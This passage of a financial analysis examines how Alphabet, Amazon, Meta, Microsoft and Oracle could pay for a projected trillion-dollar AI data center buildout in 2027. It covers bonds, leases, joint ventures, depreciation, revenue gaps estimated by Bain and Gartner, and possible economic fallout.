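Brad Gerstner, an investor, called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and guessed that builders would complete only about 25. The difference matters a lot to ICICI Bank's projection, because if the five hyperscalers need at least 20 gigawatts and take half of the world's new capacity, the world has to add about 40. If they take two-thirds, it has to add 30.

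If Gerstner's figure of 25 gigawatts is right and the companies get half of that, their 12.5 gigawatts would cost about $494 billion. Adding the $267 billion of non-AI capex brings the total to roughly $760 billion, only about 4% more than ICICI Bank's figure for 2026. Gerstner's figure is probably too low, though, since Bernstein expects 26 gigawatts in the United States alone.

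## How would the companies pay for it?

The five companies could pay for most of the projected $1.069 trillion in 2027 from operating cash flow, which will probably be a little over $900 billion. They would need about $150 billion from elsewhere, or about $190 billion if they keep paying dividends. Bond investors can probably supply that much, but they want higher yields than before, and Oracle already pays far more to borrow than the others. The companies have also taken on large obligations that don't appear in their reported debt.

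### What is left after capex

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers and still have money for shareholders. Meta's operations brought in $115.8 billion in cash in 2025, and $43.6 billion remained after capex. It paid $5.3 billion in dividends and spent $26.3 billion buying back shares, which left about $12 billion.

That surplus has largely disappeared. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, and Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five companies' capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) puts the projected shortfall at $93.4 billion. If capex is about $805 billion, the midpoint of the companies' plans for calendar 2026, that shortfall implies operating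 cash flow of about $710 billion.

Companies can stop buybacks at any time. Meta has gone further and is selling $35 billion of stock, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the newsletter Second Order by TKN. Selling shares raises money without adding debt, but it shrinks existing shareholders' stakes. Dividends are harder to cut than buybacks, because investors tend to read a cut as a sign of trouble. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle paid about $44 billion of dividends in fiscal 2025, while Amazon paid none.

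S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it covers, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) forecasts that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages corporate bonds at Invesco, an asset manager that may own the companies' debt.

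Both forecasts depend on operating cash flow growing quickly. Analysts' consensus is that it will rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion, according to *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption*, a note from Apollo, another asset manager. The $600 billion is probably the figure for 2025. But the companies could stop borrowing for capex well before operating cash flow reached $2 trillion. If capex levels off at $1.2 trillion, as in Vanguard's chart, operating cash flow growing 19% a year from 2026 would match it in 2029.

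### Arete's $600 billion gap

In September, an analyst at Arete Research, a London firm that studies technology shares, estimated that capex would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026. Arete expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their "underlying businesses" will generate in cash over the same period (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*).

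The $1.8 trillion probably covers only 2027 and 2028. The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and the August consensus for 2027 was $935 billion, which together come to almost $1.7 trillion. Adding 2028 with no growth would bring the three-year total to $2.6 trillion.

Arete's two-year figures average $900 billion of capex and $600 billion of cash a year. But if capex of about $730 billion takes nearly all of the companies' operating cash flow in 2026, they already generate more than $600 billion a year. Arete may be counting only cash from established businesses such as advertising and software, and leaving out new revenue from AI. AI revenue and outside investors would then have to cover the two-year shortfall of $600 billion between them, and the companies might need to borrow much less than that.

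### Paying for $1.069 trillion

The hyperscalers' operating cash flow of $710 billion in 2026 is a starting point for estimating the 2027 figure. Brill cites a projection that their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization will grow by an average of 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. These earnings are a rough guide to operating cash flow, although they exclude taxes and don't reflect the timing of payments.

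1. Operating cash flow grows by 30%, from $710 billion to $923 billion.
2. Capex of $1.069 trillion leaves free cash flow of minus $146 billion.
3. Dividends of $44 billion bring the shortfall to $190 billion.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth in operating cash flow, 2027 | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $852bn | −$217bn |
| 30% | $923bn | −$146bn |
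| 40% | $994bn | −$75bn |
| 51% | $1,072bn | +$3bn |

Brill's forecast of minus $200 billion in free cash flow is consistent with this. With operating cash flow of $923 billion, it implies capex of about $1.12 trillion, which is between ICICI Bank's figure and its calendar-year equivalent of $1.15 trillion.

At 30% growth, outside money would pay for about 14% of the projected capex. Without it, and with dividends unchanged, the companies would have about $880 billion to spend, plus whatever they took from savings. Their capex would then probably not exceed $1 trillion.

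### Bonds

A company that sells a $10 billion bond receives the cash upfront, pays interest each year and repays the $10 billion when the bond matures. The full amount counts as debt from the start, but it counts as capex only when the company spends it on equipment or buildings, and some may go to other things.

Brill lists what each of the five has borrowed this way in 2026.

| Company | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
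|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63bn | About $36bn | About $99bn |
| Alphabet | $45bn | About $35bn | About $80bn |
| Meta | $25bn | None listed | $25bn |
| Oracle | $25bn | None listed | $25bn |
| Microsoft | None | None | None |
| **Total** | **$158bn** | **About $71bn** | **About $229bn** |

The dollar total is close to the count by AMRO, the Asian monitoring organization, and the total for all currencies is close to ICICI Bank's $220 billion. Most of the difference between those two counts therefore probably comes from whether they include currencies other than the dollar.

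The five borrowed more than twice their projected free cash flow gap for 2026, exceeding it by about $136 billion. Dividends account for some of the difference. The companies may also have repaid old bonds, invested in other businesses or saved cash for 2027. If they exceed the 2027 gap by the same amount, they will need to raise $282 billion. ICICI Bank's forecast of $500 billion of bonds covers a wider group of AI-related companies, so the two figures are compatible.

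### Leases, joint ventures and guarantees

When a hyperscaler leases a data center, a developer raises the money upfront to build it. The developer signs the hyperscaler as a tenant, then uses the lease to get a loan. Lenders accept a little-known developer because a company such as Microsoft has promised to pay the rent.

When a finance lease begins, the tenant records the value of the future rent as a liability. Some of its debt totals may exclude this liability, because companies often list lease liabilities separately from bonds and loans. How much of the lease counts as capex depends on how each company defines capex.

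A joint venture can keep even more of the cost out of the company's accounts. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion data center, not including the servers. (The numbers are invented.)

1. The company and an investment fund set up a separate business to own the data center. The fund contributes $1.6 billion for 80% of the business, and the company contributes $0.4 billion for the other 20%.
2. The business borrows the remaining $8 billion and builds the data center.
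3. The company rents it for $1 billion a year, on a four-year lease that it can renew.
4. The business uses the rent to pay its lenders and then its owners.

If the company had built the data center itself, its capex would have risen by $10 billion. In the joint venture its capex doesn't rise, because its $0.4 billion counts as an investment in another business. The $8 billion loan doesn't count as its debt as long as it doesn't control the venture. It records a liability only for the first four years of rent, worth about $3.5 billion at an interest rate of 6%. Any servers it buys for the building still count as capex.

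Lenders would worry about a tenant that can leave after four years, so the company may add a residual value guarantee. This is a promise to pay the difference if the data center is worth less than an agreed amount. If the company guarantees $8 billion and leaves when the data center is worth $5 billion, it owes $3 billion. Until then, its accounts include only what it thinks it will probably owe, which may be nothing.

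Meta financed Hyperion, its large campus in Louisiana, in much the same way. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl were to own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%, with total development costs of about $27 billion. Meta's first leases last four years, and it gave a guarantee with a capped payment for the first 16 years of operation.

| Source of money | In the company's capex? | In its reported debt? |
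|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Yes, when it spends the cash on equipment or buildings | Yes, in full |
| Finance lease | Fully, partly or not at all, depending on the company | As a lease liability, often listed separately |
| Lease that has not begun | No | No |
| Loan to a joint venture it doesn't control | No | No |
| Residual value guarantee | No | No; the accounts include only a probable payment |

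These arrangements can reduce capex without reducing construction. They work best for buildings and power equipment, which make up about a third of a data center's cost. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that financiers are beginning to use similar structures for processors too. If that became common, the companies could add as much computing power as ICICI Bank's projection implies and still report less than $1 trillion of capex a year.

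### What the debt figures leave out

In November the US Federal Reserve took its first close look at these obligations. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun at the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the chip company Broadcom. The Fed also found at least $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. By comparison, Fed governor Michael Barr expected the seven companies' debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

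The leases are growing fast. Moody's counted $662 billion of them at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, and the Fed's total includes leases up to June 2026. Nvidia and Broadcom may account for some of the increase between the two totals, although neither runs a large cloud business.

Adding $3 trillion to $800 billion would exaggerate what the companies owe. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them, even though a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion to the Fed's total, but at an interest rate of 6% it equals about $9.7 billion of debt. The total also includes the most the companies could owe on guarantees, which they would pay only in the worst case. The Bank of England's estimate of the hyperscalers' potential exposure, just over $4 trillion, also combines debt with such commitments, according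 to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

The obligations matter most if demand for AI falls. Data centers would then be worth less, so guarantees would come due, probably while the companies' free cash flow was also falling.

Other investors would share the losses. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data center debt. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, electric utilities and related borrowers. Barr warned that investors may sell more heavily in a crisis if they can't tell who carries the risk.

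### Oracle's weaker position

Oracle generated $32.0 billion of operating cash flow, less than 5% of the five companies' total, but its $23.7 billion shortfall equals about a quarter of their combined gap. In the year to May 2026, it spent $1.74 on capex for every dollar of operating cash flow. Amazon, which also has negative free cash flow, spent $1.25 in the year to September.

The gap is likely to widen. Oracle plans to spend up to $95 billion in the year to May 2027. If it spends the full amount and its operating cash flow grows by 30%, to about $42 billion, it will have to find about $53 billion elsewhere, more than twice what it raised from bonds in 2026. Oracle needs to borrow less when customers pay for their own chips, but it then depends on those customers to keep paying.

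Oracle's spreads, the extra yield that investors demand over a similar government bond, have already widened. Brill gives this as an example of how bondholders respond when a company needs a lot of money. In the investment blog post *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record*, Mark (2026) put the yield on Oracle's long-term bonds near 7.8% around the start of August. If Oracle borrowed the whole $53 billion at that rate, it would pay $4.1 billion of interest a year, about a tenth of its operating cash flow. If the five companies together borrowed $282 billion at 6%, the annual interest would be less than 2% of their combined operating cash flow.

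Even so, Oracle alone could not make ICICI Bank's projection wrong. If investors stopped lending to Oracle and it cut capex to match its operating cash flow, the five-company total for 2027 would fall by about $53 billion, to $1.016 trillion. The total would fall further if Oracle's trouble made lenders wary of the other four companies.

### How much more can they borrow?

In August, J.P. Morgan estimated that the hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, before their share of the market began to worry investors. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reports that the bank saw the recent rise in spreads as a normal response to a faster pace of bond sales, and did not think insurers had reached their limits on lending to each company.

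Such limits can matter more than price. Suppose an insurer with $100 billion of bonds may hold no more than 2% of that, or $2 billion, in any one company's bonds. If it already owns $1.2 billion of Amazon's bonds, it can buy another $0.8 billion. A higher yield may persuade it to buy that much, but it can't buy more at any yield.

Jefferies had been gloomier two weeks earlier. It noted that the hyperscalers had issued $194 billion of investment-grade debt by July, more than any other group in the US market, and that spreads had widened for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, as ANI reported. Jefferies argued that investors were starting to question the returns on AI capex. It also thought they might look harder at the credit risk behind the companies' contracted backlog.

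Both banks can be right. J.P. Morgan estimated how many bonds investors have room to buy, while Jefferies was concerned about whether the companies' investments would earn enough to justify the debt. Investors can have room for more of a company's bonds and still demand a higher yield because they trust the company less.

The $1.7 trillion of room looks like enough. At $282 billion a year, the companies would take six years to use it up, and S&P and Brill both expect free cash flow to recover by 2029. It is also almost three times Arete's $600 billion gap. The room may be smaller if insurers treat a bond backed by Meta's rent as a loan to Meta, because data center developers' bonds would then count toward the same limit.

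If the companies borrowed the whole $1.7 trillion at 6%, the interest would be $102 billion a year, or about 11% of their estimated operating cash flow for 2027. They could carry that debt easily if cash flow tripled, but much less easily if it stopped growing. Brill calculates that the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and that their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization have risen by almost as much, $323 billion.

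The companies could still borrow in the bond market at the end of November. Brill reports that spreads on investment-grade bonds as a whole were just under 0.8 percentage points, and that heavy borrowing by technology companies had not pushed them up. High yields were attracting buyers. But investors had become stricter about data center deals, and preferred finished buildings, faster repayment and leases that tenants can't easily break. Brill was holding back money in the hope of better terms later.

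Higher spreads alone would do little to slow spending by the largest companies. An extra half percentage point on $282 billion would cost $1.4 billion a year, about 0.1% of the projected capex. The companies would be more likely to cut spending if buyers disappeared, rating agencies downgraded them or shareholders objected to the negative free cash flow.

### Do their bonds raise interest rates?

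The borrowing probably raises long-term interest rates slightly, but it can't explain most of the increase in 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield rose almost 0.8 percentage points, from a little above 4.5% in early June to 5.3% by early October. That is more than the combined effect of all 14 bond announcements in AMRO's study, which covered almost four years.

But AMRO tested only hyperscaler bonds, and other companies borrow for AI too. The Fed counted more than $680 billion of debt issued to pay for advanced computing by October 2026, about three times the value of the five companies' own bonds. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. This debt also seems to have added to total borrowing. American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, about $440 billion more than in the same months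 of 2025, though Brill attributes some of the new long-term supply to mergers and acquisitions.

The "reverse crowding out" that ICICI Bank describes could raise Treasury and corporate bond yields together without changing the spread between them, so steady spreads don't rule it out.

There were other reasons for Treasury yields to rise. The newsletter *Financed Like Utilities* (vedanjanam, 2026) links the increase in early June to a report that American employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, more than twice the forecast. The Fed then raised its interest rate in September. AI could also push rates up without any borrowing. According to a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), businesses may face higher costs while they adopt AI, before it makes them more productive. That could add to inflation for a while and give the Fed a reason to keep rates high.

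A further rise in interest rates would hurt developers more than hyperscalers, because developers borrow a larger share of what they spend. In the joint venture above, one more percentage point on the $8 billion loan would cost $80 million a year, or 8% of the rent. The owners could pass that cost on in new leases, which would raise the hyperscalers' rent even if they issued no more bonds.

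## Would revenue justify the spending, and what would follow if it did not?

If the five hyperscalers spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, those assets will need to earn about $770 billion in 2030, after running costs, to cover their depreciation and give a 12% return. Analysts forecast enough operating cash flow for that, but existing AI products alone would probably fall short. If the companies cut spending, chip and server makers would lose sales immediately, and falling share prices could spread the damage to the wider economy. India would probably gain from a mild slowdown but lose from a market panic.

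### Four years of depreciation

Suppose the companies spend $1 trillion a year, with 60% going to equipment that lasts six years and 40% to buildings that last 25.

1. Each year's equipment costs $600 billion and adds $100 billion a year to depreciation.
2. Each year's buildings cost $400 billion and add $16 billion a year.
3. By 2030 the companies own four years' worth of these assets, so the charge is four times $116 billion, or $464 billion.

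If the equipment lasts only four years, each year's purchases add $150 billion to annual depreciation instead of $100 billion, and depreciation in 2030 rises to $664 billion. The extra $200 billion would reduce profit before tax.

| Life of equipment | Depreciation in 2030 | Depreciation in 2032, if spending continues | Cost of equipment in use in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $464bn | $696bn | $3.6tn |
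| Four years | $664bn | $696bn | $2.4tn |
| Three years | $664bn | $696bn | $1.8tn |

A three-year life gives the same charge in 2030 as a four-year one, because the equipment bought in 2027 is already fully depreciated. By 2032 the charge is the same in all three cases, but with a three-year life the companies would have half as much equipment earning money as with a six-year life.

These totals leave out older assets. On the six-year assumption, the $416 billion that the companies spent in 2025 and the roughly $805 billion they plan for 2026 would add $142 billion to the 2030 charge.

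Covering depreciation only gets the companies their money back. A 12% return on the roughly $2.6 trillion of cost not yet depreciated would require another $310 billion in 2030, for a total of about $770 billion including depreciation. If the equipment lasted four years, the total would be about $925 billion.

The consensus forecast is that operating cash flow will rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion, which would cover either amount. But analysts who forecast that rise already assume that the investments will pay off, so their forecast is weak evidence of a payoff.

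### How long do AI chips stay useful?

Most AI chips are too new for anyone to know whether they will last six years. Hyperscaler capex rose sharply in 2024, and servers bought that year won't be six years old until 2030.

The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five from January 2025, because AI technology was changing so quickly. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years in the same month. Critics such as Michael Burry favor an assumption of three or four years.

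A working chip is worth running as long as customers pay more than it costs to operate. In Epoch AI's model, electricity is only 7% of a data center's yearly cost. If rent just covered the full cost and then fell by half, it would still be about seven times the electricity bill. An owner who has already paid for a server therefore has little reason to switch it off, which is a good argument that chips will have long useful lives.

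A shortage of power weakens that argument. Suppose a 100-megawatt site can't get any more electricity, and its old racks earn $600 million a year. New racks would cost about $2.7 billion and earn $1.8 billion a year from the same power. (Both earnings figures are invented.) Replacing the old racks would bring in an extra $1.2 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the new ones in a little over two years. If the owner could get power at another site, it would put the new racks there and keep the old ones running.

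Judging by what Amazon and Meta report, demand is currently strong enough to keep older chips in use, but those chips may be hard to rent out once the shortage ends. A useful life of five or six years therefore seems a reasonable estimate while computing stays scarce, and three or four would be more realistic if supply overtook demand.

### Bain's $6 trillion

The consulting firm Bain estimates that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion of annual revenue by 2031 to pay for its data centers. According to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026), Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing data centers, to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by then. Bain assumes that capex equals about 25% of revenue, as it typically does for cloud providers. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives $6 trillion.

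Bain then looks for that revenue.

| Source | Possible annual revenue by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Existing business products, such as tools for software development and customer service | $1.0tn to $1.4tn |
| Existing consumer products, from subscriptions and ads | $200bn to $400bn |
| Robots, simulations and other "physical AI" | $900bn |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400bn |
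| Chatbots with ads that replace much of web search | $100bn to $200bn or more |
| Products that don't exist yet | The rest |

At the top of Bain's ranges, existing products bring in $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion total, and the three newer markets with estimates add about $1.5 trillion. That still leaves about $2.7 trillion, or 45% of the total, to come from products that don't exist yet, such as AI-designed drugs. The estimate for physical AI is also uncertain because it assumes a 10% cut in research and manufacturing costs.

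Bain concludes that higher productivity won't pay for the data centers by itself, and Quinn (2026) writes in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI will also have to create new sources of growth. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, thinks sustainable funding would require adding about one percentage point to yearly global economic growth, according to Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* (2026). The gain is smaller in the optimistic scenario in the International Monetary Fund's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), where AI raises global output by 0.3% in 2026.

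The $6 trillion revenue figure depends heavily on the 25% ratio of capex to revenue. Meta spent 36% of its revenue on capex in 2025 and was still very profitable. If the whole industry could sustain 35%, it would need $4.3 trillion in revenue.

A year earlier, Bain applied the same ratio to a forecast of $500 billion in yearly data center investment by 2030 and concluded that it would require $2 trillion of revenue, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific's *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (2025). Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the shortfall at $800 billion, even after counting companies' savings from AI. The revenue target has since tripled because Bain tripled its spending forecast, while its view of what existing products could earn changed much less.

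At the 25% ratio of capex to revenue, ICICI Bank's projected $1.069 trillion of capex would require about $4.3 trillion of revenue. If only the 75% of capex that goes to AI is counted, AI revenue would need to reach about $3.2 trillion.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

Gartner (2026) warned in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if the industry keeps investing at its current pace.

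A write-down is a cut in an asset's recorded value, made when the asset is worth less than that value. Suppose a company bought a rack for $3 million and has depreciated it to $1.5 million after three years. If the rack is then worth only $900,000, the company writes it down by $600,000. This reduces profit by the same amount but, like depreciation, takes no cash out of the company.

Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, describes how Gartner reached its conclusion.

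1. The industry spends $7.5 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2030.
2. Data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capex and financing costs and earn a 12% return.
3. They receive no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

Gartner credits no more than 30% of AI revenue to the infrastructure. The rest goes to companies that sell models, software and services, and many of those companies own few data centers. Hong also reports that total AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030". This must be the amount for 2030 alone, because 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion, much less than $3.6 trillion.

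The 2030 cutoff makes the gap look larger than it is. The required revenue is $1 trillion more than the industry's total capex, so Gartner seems to expect owners to recover nearly all their spending by 2030, even on servers they buy that year. In the depreciation example, $2.8 trillion of the $4 trillion would still be on the companies' books at the end of 2030, and the assets would keep earning revenue.

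The gap is much smaller for 2030 alone. With the same asset lives as in the example, $7.5 trillion of spending would produce $870 billion of depreciation that year, and a 12% return on the undepreciated cost would require about $540 billion more. The total is $1.4 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion of revenue for the infrastructure. Electricity and other running costs would widen the gap, which fits Gartner's view that owners won't earn a 12% return before the end of 2032.

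The $3.5 trillion makes more sense as the value of assets that might need some write-down than as a forecast of losses. On the same assumptions, the industry's AI assets would have a recorded value of about $5 trillion at the end of 2030, so a $3.5 trillion loss would be about 70% of that value. Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*, reports that the amount at risk rises to more than $4 trillion through 2032.

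Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI are at greater risk than the hyperscalers. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030. Hyperscalers can support weak AI investments with income from their other businesses, and they could buy failed rivals' equipment cheaply instead of ordering new servers.

Gartner and Bain both see a large gap, but Gartner's revenue forecast of $4.4 trillion for 2030 is more than twice what Bain expects existing products to earn in 2031. At Bain's 25% ratio of capex to revenue, Gartner's figure would support $1.1 trillion of capex a year, enough for ICICI Bank's projection, while Bain's figure for existing products would support $300 billion to $450 billion. Gartner's figure may be higher because it includes more new products, or because it counts some money twice, for example when a business pays a software company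 that then pays for an AI model.

### What AI earns now

Cloud revenue is growing quickly but is still smaller than capex. Amazon reported $33.0 billion of AWS revenue for the third quarter of 2025. That has since grown 39%, to about $46 billion a quarter, or $184 billion a year, which is less than the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend on capex in 2026. If AWS grows 40% a year for the next two years, as Amazon expects, its yearly revenue will reach about $360 billion in late 2028.

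Jefferies estimated in August that 85% of hyperscalers' cloud revenue came from services other than AI, according to Business Today's *The AI reality check* (2026). If the same share applied to AWS, its AI revenue would be less than $30 billion a year.

AI would then explain only about half of AWS's growth. For every $100 that AWS earned a year ago, it now earns $139, of which 15%, or $21, would come from AI. Even if AWS had earned nothing from AI a year ago, $18 of the $39 increase would have come from other services. Some of that $18 may still depend on AI, because customers who run AI also pay for storage and databases.

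Jefferies' estimate also leaves out AI that the companies use in their own products. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the latest quarter, probably in part because AI chose better ads, but Meta doesn't report that gain separately from ordinary growth in advertising.

Business customers have been cautious. In May, Gartner (2026) found that organizations preferred small efficiency projects to major changes, and that technology managers struggled to prove the value of their AI spending. Gartner still expected 2026 to be the turning point.

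### The $2.1 trillion backlog

Customers have promised far more revenue than the cloud companies earn today. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle had a combined contracted backlog of about $2.1 trillion at the end of March 2026, up 184% in a year, according to Jefferies figures that ANI reported. Spread evenly over five years, the backlog would bring in $420 billion a year.

A large part of the backlog depends on OpenAI. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If both amounts had changed little by March, OpenAI accounted for more than a quarter of the $2.1 trillion backlog.

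OpenAI can pay these bills only from its sales or with money from investors and lenders. If it fell short, the cloud companies could rent the servers to someone else, but probably for less, since other AI companies might be cutting back at the same time.

The cloud companies also own stakes in some of their customers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, another AI developer that buys their computing. A hyperscaler that invests $10 billion in such a company may get much of it back as cloud revenue. These sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a bank or hospital that pays with money from its own customers. If investors lost confidence in AI developers, the hyperscalers' cloud revenue and the value of their investments could fall at the same time.

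### Why falling prices cut both ways

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test of ability, was falling about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, for example, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents a question in less than 18 months.

Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers revenue depends on how much more of it people use. Suppose a data center does 100 million tasks a year at $1 each. Better software then lets the same servers do 13 times as many tasks, and competition cuts the price to 7.7 cents. The data center would then have to sell about 1.3 billion tasks a year to keep its revenue at $100 million.

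| Growth in use | Tasks | Revenue | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 million | $100m | All of them |
| 5-fold | 500 million | $38m | 38% of them |
| 13-fold | 1.3 billion | $100m | All of them |
| 20-fold | 2 billion | $154m | 54% more |

If use grows more than 13-fold, the owner earns more and has a reason to build. Less growth would leave some servers idle, and the owner may have to write down their value.

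Many customers will pay for a better model that can do harder work, so total spending can rise even as the price of any particular ability falls sharply. Cheap AI would also help with the new products Bain is counting on, because robots and drug companies may need far more computing than is affordable at today's prices.

Falling prices are a greater financial risk to owners of old chips when newer chips account for part of the drop. Suppose software makes every server four times as productive, and new chips provide the rest of the 13-fold improvement. An old server would do four times as much work at a thirteenth of the price per unit of work, so it would earn 31% as much as before. Its owner might keep it running but would struggle to recover the purchase price.

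So far, use seems to be growing fast enough to fill the servers. AWS's yearly growth rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39% in the third quarter of 2026, while AI was getting much cheaper, though this doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth.

### Comparisons with railroads and the dotcom boom

SBI Funds, an Indian asset manager, projects that AI capex will average 3.6% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032. It estimates that investment reached 2.2% of GDP in the 19th-century railroad boom and 1.1% in the dotcom boom in 2000, according to IANS's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026). In a US economy of about $33 trillion, 3.6% is $1.2 trillion a year, and ICICI Bank's figure for 2027 would be about 3.2%.

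The comparison with 2000 depends on what counts as dotcom investment. Goldman Sachs calculated that spending of $700 billion would match the telecom boom of the late 1990s. That is a little over 2% of GDP, about twice SBI Funds' figure. SBI Funds also compares a forecast with past spending, and many of the AI companies' data centers are outside the United States.

AI equipment also wears out faster than the railroads and fiber-optic cables built in earlier booms, which could serve later users for decades even when the original investors lost money. In the depreciation example, 60% of the money goes to equipment that lasts six years or less. The buildings and power connections would still be useful after a crash, but most of today's chips would not.

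Share prices look less extreme than in 2000. IMF (2025) saw parallels with the dotcom boom because optimism about a new technology was raising share prices, investment and consumer spending together. But in January 2026 the IMF estimated that US shares were potentially overvalued by only about half as much as in the dotcom era. Earnings were stronger, so prices had risen less relative to them.

### From a spending cut to a slowdown

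If the hyperscalers spent $1.069 trillion in 2027 and cut that by 20% the next year, suppliers would lose $214 billion of sales. Chip and server makers would lose the most, because hyperscalers can cancel server orders more easily than half-finished buildings.

If hyperscalers cut their orders, accounting rules would make total corporate profits fall quickly. When a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of servers, the supplier records the whole sale at once, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over six years at $10 billion a year. In a boom, this difference in timing raises their combined profits. If the orders stop, the supplier loses those sales immediately, while the hyperscaler still records $10 billion a year in depreciation on the servers it already has. The hyperscaler's free cash flow would improve, though, so it could borrow less.

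A cut in spending would next affect the countries that make the hardware, which would lose some of the growth they are expected to gain from the boom. In October the IMF raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI equipment (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). IMF head Kristalina Georgieva estimated that the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones (Business Standard, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*).

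Share prices could fall before anyone cancels an order. Korean shares fell 16.2% in October 2026 and Taiwanese shares 5.7%, even though the hyperscalers' capex guidance barely changed that month. Investors already expect earnings to grow quickly. Jefferies estimated that earnings per share at a group of American AI companies could grow by 48% a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with 23% for the wider market. If the AI companies' earnings grew by only 23% a year, they would be 31% lower than expected at the end of 2027, and the companies' shares would fall by the same percentage if investors paid the same multiple of earnings.

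Falling share prices would lead American households that own shares to spend less. For example, if households lost $5 trillion and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $150 billion less, or nearly 0.5% of US GDP. The IMF warned in January that lower expectations for AI could cut investment and set off an abrupt market fall that spreads beyond AI companies.

The $214 billion cut in capex equals about 0.65% of US GDP, but its direct effect on US growth would be smaller because some of the money would have gone to imports or foreign data centers. If that share were half, domestic output would fall by about 0.3%, and foreign suppliers would absorb most of the remaining loss.

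Even the plateau in ICICI Bank's projection would remove some support for growth. GDP growth depends on how much spending rises, so capex that stays at $1 trillion would add nothing to it directly. The projected $340 billion increase in 2027, by contrast, equals about 1% of US GDP before subtracting imports. A plateau wouldn't necessarily cause a recession, though. The IMF already assumes in its October forecast that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and it still expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

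A stock market fall would be worse. The IMF modeled a moderate correction in AI shares combined with tighter lending conditions, and found it would cut global growth by 0.4 percentage points. That would reduce growth in 2027 from the IMF's forecast of 3.4% to 3.0%. A deeper fall would do more damage, especially if lenders to data center developers also lost money.

### Would India gain or lose?

Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, expects any AI correction in richer countries to bring some money to India. Dey (2026) reports in *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing* that Malhotra also listed high AI share prices among five major risks to the global financial system. SBI Funds similarly argues that AI has drawn money away from most other investments, so some of it should move elsewhere if the boom weakens.

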